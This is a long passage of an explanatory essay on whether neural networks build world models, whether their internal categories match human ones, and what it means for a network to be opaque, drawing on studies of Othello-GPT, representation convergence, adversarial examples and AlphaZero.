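The first concerns the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as any two words, so the network has to learn from scratch which ones are close together. It never quite did. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that a circular orbit turned into a blurry cloud in its internal coordinates. Without reliable distances there is little hope of a law that depends on distance. They therefore used the coordinates themselves as inputs. (A much smaller number of intervals also helped.)

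With plain numbers, however, small errors build up when the network predicts from its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. The second change added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs.

Even then, the transformer learned ellipses rather than forces when it was given 100 past positions. Linear probes recovered the length and width of each orbit almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). The third change limited the network's input to the two latest positions. The probes then recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the shape of the ellipse less well.

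Two positions are enough for Newton's method because of how gravity works over a short time Δt. In units that make the sun's pull equal to 1 at distance 1, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² r(t) / |r(t)|³

where r is now the planet's position as seen from the sun. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit is at (1, 0), was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago, and Δt is 0.2. The first two terms continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The last term pulls the planet 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is back on the circle. With only two positions there is no curve to fit an ellipse to, so computing the pull is the obvious way left to predict well.

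The reply shows that the 2025 result is not a general limit on transformers, but it gives weaker evidence that transformers discover Newtonian mechanics. Liu and colleagues rely on probes, so they haven't shown that the network uses the force in its predictions. They also kept the sun's mass fixed, whereas it varied in the original study. The third change would not work there as it stands, because two positions reveal a planet's velocity but not its sun's mass. That change also depends on already knowing that two positions are enough, which gives the network a large hint.

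The networks with longer contexts predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise, while computing forces from two points does not. Anyone choosing between these networks by accuracy would have picked one that fit ellipses, as Kepler did, over one that computed forces, as Newton did.

### What next-step prediction leaves out

Vafa and colleagues proposed that a network whose assumptions don't match the true state of the world may instead group together states that allow the same next moves. In the corridor, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same moves, and the networks confused these positions with each other more than with the ends. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole Othello board, the boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards.

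A transformer trained on Othello moves and then fine-tuned to report which colour had more discs was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained on the task from scratch. A list of legal moves doesn't show how many discs each colour has, so the earlier training must have left useful information about the rest of the board.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) suggests how both findings could be true. The study uses random walks on a grid that must end at a given square after exactly 20 steps. Suppose the walker is two squares to the right of the goal with ten steps left. The next step has a 36% chance of going left, 24% each of going up or down, and 16% of going right. The probabilities are the same if the walker is one square to the right with five steps left, although the rest of the walk will be different. A network that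 only has to predict the next step doesn't need to distinguish between the two situations.

In small transformers, the walker's position and the time could be read from the activations just after the attention part of the layer. This internal map was nearly the same for walks with one goal, two goals or obstacles. Closer to the output, the activations reflected the next-step probabilities instead, and the maps for the different kinds of walk diverged. Tests of the same network could therefore disagree, because a probe in the middle would find a map while a test of the outputs would find mainly what is needed to predict the next step. LSTMs predicted the walks just as well without a separate map stage, so accurate prediction doesn't require one.

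### A collection of local rules

The main alternative to the world-model hypothesis is that a network has learned many local rules, often called a bag of heuristics. Each rule gives the right answer for some kinds of input, and no shared internal state connects them. For example, a network trained on taxi routes might contain thousands of rules such as "after two moves north on this avenue, a move west is usually legal."

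In *LLM world models are mental* (2025), Robertson and Wolff gave language models the source code of diagrams of pulley systems and asked for each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. Systems with more pulleys tend to have a higher mechanical advantage, but some pulleys only redirect the rope and don't increase it. The number of pulleys was the strongest predictor of the models' answers, which suggests that they relied on a rule that more pulleys mean a higher mechanical advantage. The best model, GPT-4o, was right only 26.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible values. Its answers still varied somewhat with the true mechanical advantage after accounting for the numbers of pulleys and ropes, so it may have combined the rule with a rough model of the system. All the models in the study date from 2024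 or earlier.

No list of correct answers can rule out local rules, because a large enough collection will produce any finite list. Several other kinds of evidence do bear on it:

- If a network has a single state for each situation, it should not matter how the situation came about. Local rules that look at recent moves will often disagree about two routes to the same place, which the compression measure picks up.
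- A world model should make new tasks easier when they depend on the same state, whereas a rule for legal moves is of no use for counting discs.
- A change to one part of a shared state should alter every output that depends on that part. The flipped discs in Othello-GPT passed this test.
- Unusual combinations should hurt a collection of rules more than a world model, as the detours did with the shortest-route networks.

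The evidence from Othello is mixed on this point. Vafa and colleagues cite work that found a bag of heuristics inside an Othello network, and similar findings for arithmetic. But a network can use heuristics and also have an internal model of the board. The rule "this square is legal if the one next to it is yours and the one after that is mine" involves only three squares, and the network applies it by consulting its internal board. The flipped discs are strong evidence for that board, but they don't show how many separate rules the network uses to fill it in or read it.

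### Structure that a model encodes but does not use

General-purpose language models often encounter structure that is new to them in their input, like the layout of a building in a story. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested how models handle such structure. They assigned an unrelated common word to each square of a grid and showed the model only a long list of the words passed on a random walk over it. As earlier researchers had found, once the model had read enough of the list, its activations for the words were arranged like the grid, with neighbouring words close together.

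Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models could use this arrangement. They added a few examples of a simple rule, such as replacing each word with the word two rows below it, and asked the models to apply it to a new word. Four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families got at most about 40% right on a four-by-four grid with the simpler rules, and they did worse in most other settings. When the researchers wrote out the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The models could continue the random walk when they had to answer immediately, but they struggled when a few formatting tokens came between the walk and their answer.

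Lepori and colleagues call such a representation *inert* because the model contains the information but doesn't use it to answer. Judged by a probe alone, the model would have seemed to succeed. They couldn't examine the internals of GPT-5 or the Gemini 2.5 models, but they gave them the same task and let them reason in writing first. These models did clearly better when the words lay along a line, and their accuracy fell sharply on grids. With the coordinates written out, the two Gemini models made almost no mistakes.

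How a problem is written also affects models' performance when they have all the information they need. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same mazes as a list of which squares are connected and as a grid of characters with a symbol for each wall. Each entry in the table shows how many of 50 five-by-five mazes a model solved.

| Model and prompt | List of connections | Grid of characters |
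|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to reason step by step | 86% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, basic prompt | 8% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, told to reason step by step | 78% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to reason step by step | 30% | 32% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack a robust model of space, because their scores differ between two forms of the same maze. The results fit that conclusion but don't establish it. A model can solve the list version by following connections one at a time, without representing the layout, so the 86% is not evidence of a map. A model may also misread the characters and then reason well about the wrong maze, so the 34% is not good evidence that it lacks a map. With the basic prompt, Gemini scores higher on the character version than on the list version, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the method the prompt encourages. Li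 and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only behaviour, and that the models may encode the layout without using it consistently.

### Whether coherence is all or nothing

People's mental maps are not coherent either. Many people say that Reno is north-east of San Diego, because Nevada is east of California, but it is north-west. People also tend to judge the distance from an ordinary building to a famous landmark as shorter than the distance back. A paper map could not show two different distances between the same two points, just as it could not have a street that is labelled north-west and runs east. Few would conclude that people have no mental map of their city and get around by local rules alone, though they surely use some local rules as well.

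Coherence is better treated as a matter of degree, and a model can be coherent for some tasks but not others. The network trained on random routes scored 0.50 on compression but still completed 97% of its routes when half of its moves were replaced at random. The shortest-route network was better than most taxi drivers at finding the shortest way across Manhattan, but it often failed to complete its route after one wrong turn. Asking whether each network "has a world model" hides this difference in how well they handle detours.

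## Whether a network's categories match human ones

A network can build a coherent model of the world from useful categories that people don't expect and have to discover. The taxi network grouped intersections by the moves they allowed. Othello-GPT classified discs as "mine" or "yours", while researchers were looking for black and white.

### Inputs, categories and purposes

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt* for the world as an animal perceives it, given its senses and needs. His best-known example is the tick, which waits on a twig until it smells an acid from mammals' skin, then drops and searches for a warm place to bite. A tick and a passing hiker have different inputs, because the tick can't see the hiker and the hiker doesn't notice the acid. The tick's categories also differ from the hiker's, since it doesn't distinguish between dogs, deer and hikers, and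 so does its purpose, which is to find blood.

These differences can occur separately. Russian and English speakers have the same eyes, but Russian has separate everyday words for dark and light blue. A cook and a botanist see the same tomato and classify it differently because they want different things from it. With a neural network, it helps to know which difference is behind a mismatch. Richer data might remove a difference in inputs, but it won't make a network group things as people do if its training rewards something else. (On teleosemantic theories, a difference in what training selected a state for can even change what the state represents.)

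### The case for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that large networks are converging on the same representation even when their inputs differ. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The argument has three main premises:

1. Pictures, sentences and sounds are different records of one world.
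2. Training narrows the range of representations that work. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions, more strongly as they grow.
3. The representation that remains is a statistical model of the events behind the records, so it is the same for every kind of record.

The third premise has a mathematical version. Some networks learn by distinguishing pairs of things that occur close together from random pairs. Under idealised conditions, the similarity between such a network's internal states for a and b approaches the following quantity, up to a constant:

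PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose lightning occurs in 1% of short time intervals, thunder in 1%, and both in 0.5%. They then occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the formula gives log 50, or about 3.9. If every event had exactly one picture and one sentence, a network trained on pictures and a network trained on sentences would arrive at the same number.

Real pictures and sentences don't pair off like this. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a picture, and that words may not capture a total eclipse. They expect the argument to hold only for networks that do well on many tasks, since a special-purpose network may use shortcuts. They also note that AI researchers often aim for human-like performance, which could make networks more alike whatever the world is like.

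Even if networks converge, concluding that they converge on human categories requires a fourth premise, that brains are under the same pressures. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks' internal states resemble brain activity, and argue that brains and networks both have to extract structure from images and sounds. But brains also have to keep a body alive, and no language model is trained to do that.

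### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers compare two networks by checking which items each one treats as similar. They can't compare the activations number by number, because the fifth number in one network doesn't correspond to the fifth number in the other. For example, they might give an image network photographs of four objects and a language model captions for the same photographs, then compare which objects each network treats as similar.

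| Item | Nearest for the image network | Nearest for the language model | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | Tennis ball | Orange | no |
| Orange | Lemon | Lemon | yes |
| Tennis ball | Lemon | Racket | no |
| Racket | Tennis ball | Tennis ball | yes |

The networks agree on two of four nearest neighbours, so their score is 0.5, while random choices would average one in three. For n items and the k nearest neighbours of each, the score is

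s = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the neighbours that networks A and B give item i. Chance agreement is k/(n − 1). With k = 3, the score in the example would be 1 whatever the networks did, because each item has only three possible neighbours.

Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models using 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, measuring how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the models shared. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten on average. That is still about 16 times the chance level. They leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

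### How much agreement survives closer tests

Larger networks can score higher for reasons unrelated to the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two. Wider networks have more numbers in each internal state, which raises chance resemblance on measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues paired the pictures with the wrong captions many times and found the threshold τ that only about 5% of the resulting scores exceeded. They then rescaled the real score:

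corrected score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its neighbour agreement with vision models stayed at about 0.85. For a common measure of the whole arrangement, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances.

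*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) objects that 1,024 pictures are too few. In such a small set, an item's nearest neighbour may be only vaguely similar to it, and two networks can agree on that neighbour because the set contains nothing closer. Among millions of pictures, an image network might match a photograph of a car with a car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with a caption about the same model of car. When the researchers enlarged the set to 15 million, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large sets. Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable only if the number of neighbours grew with the set, to 1% of all items. The two kinds of network therefore agree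 on broad categories and much less on finer ones.

Vision and language models could disagree because their inputs differ, since a short caption leaves out most of a picture. Koepke and colleagues tested this by giving language models captions of up to 500 words. Agreement with vision models improved up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, then levelled off. It reached only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models on a measure that ranks all pairs of pictures by similarity. The remaining difference isn't noise, because language models from different families ranked pictures within a category almost identically (0.94 to 0.98). Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models have different Umwelten. Even 500 words omit a lot, so differing inputs could still explain the gap, but the levelling off suggests that longer captions would not close it.

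Two later papers disagree about how to read these measurements. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found the shortest network of links connecting all the items for each model, then compared these networks. More capable models shared more links, but the trend faded when the lengths of the links also had to match. The paper infers that models converge on relations across the whole set, not just among close neighbours. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one.

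Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend because of how it treats the best match among layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend with language-model size kept its direction. It is therefore unsettled whether networks are converging on the whole arrangement, but there is good evidence that they share broad categories.

### Colours and sounds learned from text

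Networks that agree with each other don't necessarily agree with people. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) compared similarity ratings from GPT models with people's. The models rated how similar two stimuli were, such as two tones given by their frequencies or two colours given by numerical codes.

| Stimuli | Highest correlation reported with people |
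|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 0.89 |
| Colours | 0.84 |
| Consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 0.42 |

The result for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human ratings correlated with each other at only 0.63. For pitch, the models reproduced the tendency of Western listeners to hear notes an octave apart as especially similar. The models can't have memorised the human ratings for pitch and consonants, because the researchers had newly collected them.

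GPT-4 could give these ratings without a model of hearing, because people have written a lot about music theory. When asked to explain its ratings, it mentioned octaves for 10 of 13 pairs an octave apart. Similarly, it might have used the colour codes to calculate how close two colours are. But when the researchers replaced the codes with colour names, the correlation was still 0.79, about the same as when GPT-4 was given the colours as images (0.77). So text contains enough information to predict many sensory judgements, though the study doesn't show what internal states the models use.

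The language of the question also affected the categories. Marjieh and colleagues asked people and models to choose a name for each of 330 colour samples from a list of 15. When asked in Russian, GPT-4 separated dark from light blue much as Russian speakers do, although the colour codes were the same as in English. But it chose "turquoise" as the main name for 46 samples, while people did so for 15.

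Studies of networks' internal states give mixed results for colour. Abdou and colleagues found some resemblance to human colour space in models trained on text, and Huh and colleagues derived a roughly similar arrangement from how often colours occur together in images. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that models arranged colours in partly the same way across languages, but the arrangement matched human colour space only weakly and only in some layers. The paper suggests that colour words occur in similar contexts in different languages, so the similarity reflects how the words are used more than the colours themselves. Two networks can therefore develop similar representations that do not match human perception.

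Text also seems to convey some aspects of a concept better than others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. Models trained without sensory input reproduced the human ratings for aspects unrelated to the senses and movement, but not for sensory and motor aspects. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study in which fine-tuning on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' sensory ratings. This may mean that the models already had some of the information, or only that they learned how people answer.

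### Patterns that people overlook

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although people notice little or no difference. This works because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a network scores a 10,000-pixel picture for "dog" by a weighted sum of its pixels, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising the brightness by 0.01 where the weight is positive and lowering it by the same amount where the weight is negative adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 to the score. A score of −0.5 becomes 0.5, and the picture looks the same. Real image classifiers are more complicated, but small changes to many pixels can affect them in a similar way.

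*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that when adversarial examples, pictures altered slightly to cause errors, fool a network, the network is often responding to patterns that really do predict the right answer rather than malfunctioning. Let y be 1 for dogs and −1 for other things, and let f(x) measure some pattern in picture x. The pattern is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to each picture. Training that rewards only accuracy does not discourage a network from using patterns that are useful but not robust.

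Ilyas and colleagues altered small photographs of ten kinds of object until a trained network put them in the wrong category, then labelled each one with that category. To a person, the photographs look mislabelled, with dogs called cats and ships called frogs. The researchers trained a new network only on these photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, all pictures of one category received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on their visible content would answer wrongly. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something useful from the alterations.

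Later work has narrowed the claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that taught a new network nothing useful, which shows that some adversarial images exploit only flaws in a particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the fragile patterns were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of images. These patterns may therefore reflect one kind of training more than they reflect the world.

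People are also slightly sensitive to the small image changes that can mislead networks. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people pairs of altered pictures and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when the changes were very small. People and networks therefore differ partly in degree, but a network can base a decision on a pattern that barely affects a person's decision.

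### Chess ideas without names

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. It has the same information about the board and the same aim as a human player, so any difference between its ideas and a human's is hard to attribute to either.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) showed that linear probes could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations. The convergence view would predict this, but the probes could find only concepts that people had already named.

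In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players might lack. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior sequences it had considered, and searched for a direction in its activations that scored higher along the preferred sequence, using as few activations as possible. To test whether a direction captured something teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that were strong examples of it and checked whether that version then chose better moves in new positions. They also kept only directions that fitted positions from AlphaZero's own games better than positions from human games.

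Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions. They received no names or definitions for the concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from learning to expect unusual moves. Still, it suggests that people can learn part of a network's category from examples before anyone has named it.

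### When something does the work of a concept

Even when a network can sort things correctly, it may not have a concept in the human sense. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, uses a modest standard for having concepts, one that some animals could meet. A creature must be able to combine its representations in different ways and use them when what they represent is absent. For example, a dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat seems to combine one representation with two others. Alex, a parrot, could report whether two objects it had never seen shared a colour or a shape, which suggests it had separate concepts of colour and shape.

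Boge doubts that current networks meet even this standard, partly because of the mistakes they make. He proposes that they have *functional concept proxies*, internal structures that provide the same abilities as a concept, or better ones, but fail in some circumstances in ways that show they are not concepts. A network's state for "dog" might work on almost every ordinary photograph but fail after a change no person would notice. People make odd mistakes too, so a single failure isn't enough to tell a proxy from a concept. Boge's distinction is most useful as a reason to test a state in unusual combinations before giving it a human name.

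A proxy can also be better than any concept people have. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from his questioner's body. Researchers use his name for networks that succeed by relying on something irrelevant. In what Boge calls the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", a network instead relies on a real and reliable pattern that no person can yet recognise. He discusses AlphaFold2, which in a 2020 competition predicted the structures of about two thirds of the test proteins to within experimental accuracy. Scientists can use such predictions without learning which patterns in the sequences produced them.

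### A patient's sex in a retinal photograph

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, it would correctly identify which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known this was possible. They examine the same kind of photograph for disease, so they have no reason to learn the difference.

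If the convergence view extended to such a narrow task, people should be able to recognise what the network found once they looked for it, whereas on the divergence view the network may depend on patterns that mean nothing to people. Delavari and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a similar network and proposed 14 differences between male and female eyes after studying pictures of the regions that influenced it. Tests on two further sets of photographs confirmed five of them. In men, for example, the blood vessels were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic nerve was darker. They then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had guessed a person's sex no better than chance before the training and did clearly better after it.

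So at least some of the relevant differences were visible to people all along. This supports a weak form of convergence, in which people can learn a category that a network has led them to. Delavari and colleagues confirmed that the eyes differ, but they didn't show that the network uses those differences. It might rely on the vessels, or on a fragile pattern that happens to accompany them. Someone could test this by lengthening the vessels in a photograph, changing nothing else, and checking whether the network's answer moves towards "male". If the five differences explained only a small part of its accuracy, the rest could still come from patterns that people can't learn to see.

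### Interpreting a category that has no name

Schut and colleagues first found a direction and then learned what it meant from positions and moves, so nobody had to guess the category in advance, as they would with a probe. They tested understanding by having grandmasters use the concept on new positions, without requiring them to name it.

A network can also look more disorderly than it is when observers lack names for its categories. Someone without the concept of a mammal might call a neuron polysemantic because it responds to both whales and bats. The opposite mistake is to accept a familiar name too quickly. If researchers found an internal state behind GPT-4's use of "turquoise" and gave it that label, the label would seem right for typical samples. But it would lead them to the wrong prediction for the colours that GPT-4 mostly calls turquoise and people mostly call something else,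 which make up at least 31 of the 330.

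## What it means for a network to be opaque

Researchers can see every number in a network and still misread its categories. In 2025 Amodei admitted that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", a fact that often alarms people outside the field. When a model summarises a financial document, for example, nobody can say precisely why it chose certain words or why it sometimes makes a mistake.

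A network can remain opaque even when researchers can measure every part of it. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and everything the network encountered in training. They still have to work out what it would mean to understand how the network computes.

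### Opacity, secrecy, randomness and size

A network is opaque to people who have no description of it that they can follow and use to explain or predict what it does. A copy of the weights isn't such a description. They can run the copy to see exactly what the network outputs for one input, but they can't predict its output for the next input without running it again.

Opacity is different from secrecy. Llama 3.1 405B is opaque even though anyone can download its weights. A bank might hide a rule that rejects every applicant below a certain income, but the bank would still understand the rule.

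Randomness does not make a network opaque. A chatbot's answers vary because a program draws each token at random. If the program always took the most probable token, the answers would stop varying, but the model would be no easier to understand.

Size makes a network harder to understand, but a large system can have a simple description. A program that adds up a billion receipts performs a huge number of steps, yet "it adds up the receipts" describes them all. *On Simplicity and Complexity* includes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons with connections so regular that six numbers describe its activity. Small networks can also be hard to interpret. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that researchers have not readily managed to turn even the fairly trivial networks that recognise handwritten digits into something people can read.

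### Three levels of understanding

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of understanding a system that processes information: its goal, the algorithm that achieves the goal, and the hardware that carries out the algorithm.

| Level | Storeroom controller | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the light on while anyone is inside | Predict the next token |
| Algorithm | Keep a running count | Mostly unknown |
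| Hardware | A chip that stores a number | Chips that multiply and add |

Someone can understand a system at one level without understanding it at another. The storeroom controller could keep its count on a chip or with pebbles in a jar and still use the same algorithm. It could also achieve the same goal with a different algorithm, such as recounting the whole list of events each time.

A language model's developers choose its training goal, and engineers know how the chips multiply. But they mostly don't know the algorithm, such as the steps by which the model works out that the key is in the chest. The weights and activations record every multiplication in those steps but don't show what the steps are. Even the goal is less clear than it looks, because a network can learn smaller tasks that serve that goal. For example, Othello-GPT's developers trained it to predict moves, and it learned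 to track the board.

### Opaque to whom, and why

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as opaque to a person at a particular time if she doesn't then know everything about it that is relevant to knowledge. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, for example, were opaque to everyone in 2014 and much less so once Olah and colleagues had studied them. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "opacity" both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of the people trying to understand them. Humphreys's definition combines the two, but it leaves open which facts about a network are relevant. Somebody has to specify them unless every weight is relevant, in which case nobody will ever find a large network transparent.

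Humphreys also described opaque processes as too fast for people to follow. Creel replies in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet a person can check it afterwards. Slowing down a large program doesn't necessarily help. Llama 3.1 405B does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so a person checking one per second would need about 13,000 years for a single token. Even if they finished, they might know that every step was correct without knowing how the steps together produced the answer.

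In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and mathematical form of machine learning. A company may hide how its spam filter works, which disclosure would fix. A customer may be unable to read the filter's code, but training in programming would help. Even an expert with full access may find that the filter combines thousands of small clues in a way that doesn't correspond to any reason a person would give for calling a message spam. Burrell describes this last problem as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation with many variables and reasoning on a human scale. It is the hardest of the three to fix, and the one Amodei's statement is about.

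### Algorithm, code and run

Creel divides transparency according to what a person knows about a program. *Functional* transparency means knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Climate models often lack it because their developers add local fixes that make the models work but have no basis in theory. As these fixes accumulate, a model may no longer follow its original algorithm.

*Structural* transparency means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists widely used two software packages, CLASS and CAMB, without noticing certain errors in them until a team ran the same calculation in both and compared the results.

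*Run* transparency means knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data from a telescope carried by a balloon, and reading the code would not reveal this. Some programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend use the number of earlier arrests. If police arrest one group more often for the same crimes, the scores will be biased even if the code contains no mistake.

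A person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. Someone could trace every neuron's response to a picture in a small neural network and still not know why the network classified the picture correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. Creel points out that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, one that trains the network and one that the network learns. Developers have to discover the learned algorithm because they wrote only the one that trains the network.

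Partial transparency can be enough for a particular purpose. A defendant who suspects a risk score is biased needs to know about the data, and an explanation of each neuron's behavior would probably not help.

### How a network learned and what it learned

Philosophers also distinguish between not knowing *how* a network learned and not knowing *what* it learned. The first concerns the path from the starting weights to the final ones. *The Opacity of Descent* argues that researchers can't foresee what kind of solution gradient descent will find, and can understand the learned features only after training. The edge detectors are a very small example of this, since changing one starting weight led training to a different solution.

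Boge's worry about AlphaFold2 concerns what a network learned, because scientists can use its predictions without knowing which patterns it found.

Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the other. Researchers know what InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to, but not why training produced them in that form. For the network that recognises a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, the developers could have recorded every change to every weight and still not known which differences between eyes it had learned to detect. They could look for those differences by altering the photographs, without studying the training.

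### The argument that opacity is permanent

Some opacity may never go away. The main argument for this, which draws on Lillicrap and Kording, has two premises:

1. Understanding a network requires a description of how it works that is short enough for a person to grasp.
2. A network that performs a complicated task well may have no such description.

If both are true, people may never understand some networks, however good their tools become.

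Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the second premise with games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. People have long written instructional books about it, but any small set of rules leaves out much that would improve a player's moves.

Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of networks that know as much about the world as people do. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and much else that doesn't follow from any general principle. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object, and a network that matches them has to store these facts. According to Lillicrap and Kording, researchers trying to shrink networks that classify everyday photographs couldn't readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and even the shrunken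 networks were not understandable in any meaningful sense.

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that studying how a network learns is more promising than studying the trained network. The code that defines and trains a network may be under 100 lines long, and students can understand it. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may eventually understand a trained network, and suggest that researchers might also look for a proof that this is impossible.

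### Whether a short description exists

A game can have a simple strategy even if there are a huge number of ways to play it out. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With a billion stones, there are far too many possible sequences of moves to list, but a player who can leave a multiple of four stones after every turn will always win. The evidence that Go has no simple strategy is that people have looked for one for a long time and not found it.

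Most arbitrary objects have no short description. There are about a million strings of 20 binary digits but only 1,022 strings of one to nine binary digits, so any coding system can give a code that short to at most one in a thousand of the longer strings. A trained network's weights are not arbitrary, because training favours weights that work on many examples, and one way to achieve this is to find a regularity that the examples share.

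A network learning to add hours on a twelve-hour clock could memorise the answers to all 144 pairs of hours, or it could learn to add the two numbers and subtract 12 if the result is more than 12. Researchers have seen small networks switch from memorising to a more general method long after learning their training examples, an effect called grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall when this happens. So training can make a network easier to describe, though not necessarily when it is learning facts about balloons, which no general rule can replace.

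A network can also have a short description that no one has noticed. Othello-GPT's representation of the board seemed complicated until researchers labeled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". So failing to find a short description is weak evidence that none exists, especially if researchers have tried only familiar categories.

Lillicrap and Kording set a demanding test for a useful description of a network. People must be able to use it to write the network directly, without training. Researchers have since come close to passing this test for InceptionV1's curve detectors, which they rebuilt by hand from an account of how the detectors work. Nobody has done this for a whole large language model. The second premise may therefore be true of an entire network but not of many of its parts.

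### Whether understanding has to be short

The first premise is also doubtful, because people understand many things that have no short description. Nobody could summarise a thousand-page dictionary without losing most of the definitions, but anyone who knows the alphabet can find a word in it. Similarly, a network's stored facts might be too many to summarise even though the method for retrieving them is simple. The single list of numbers that took a language model from various countries to their capitals is a small example, though it didn't always work.

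People also understand large systems one part at a time. An engineer can explain an aircraft's fuel system without knowing how the radio works, because the two affect each other in only a few ways. This approach may not work for a network whose parts all affect one another. Marr described processes in which many things act at once and their interaction is "its own simplest description". If a network's answers come from such a process, a list of its parts won't explain them. It is an open question how much of a large network can be explained part by part, as an aircraft can.

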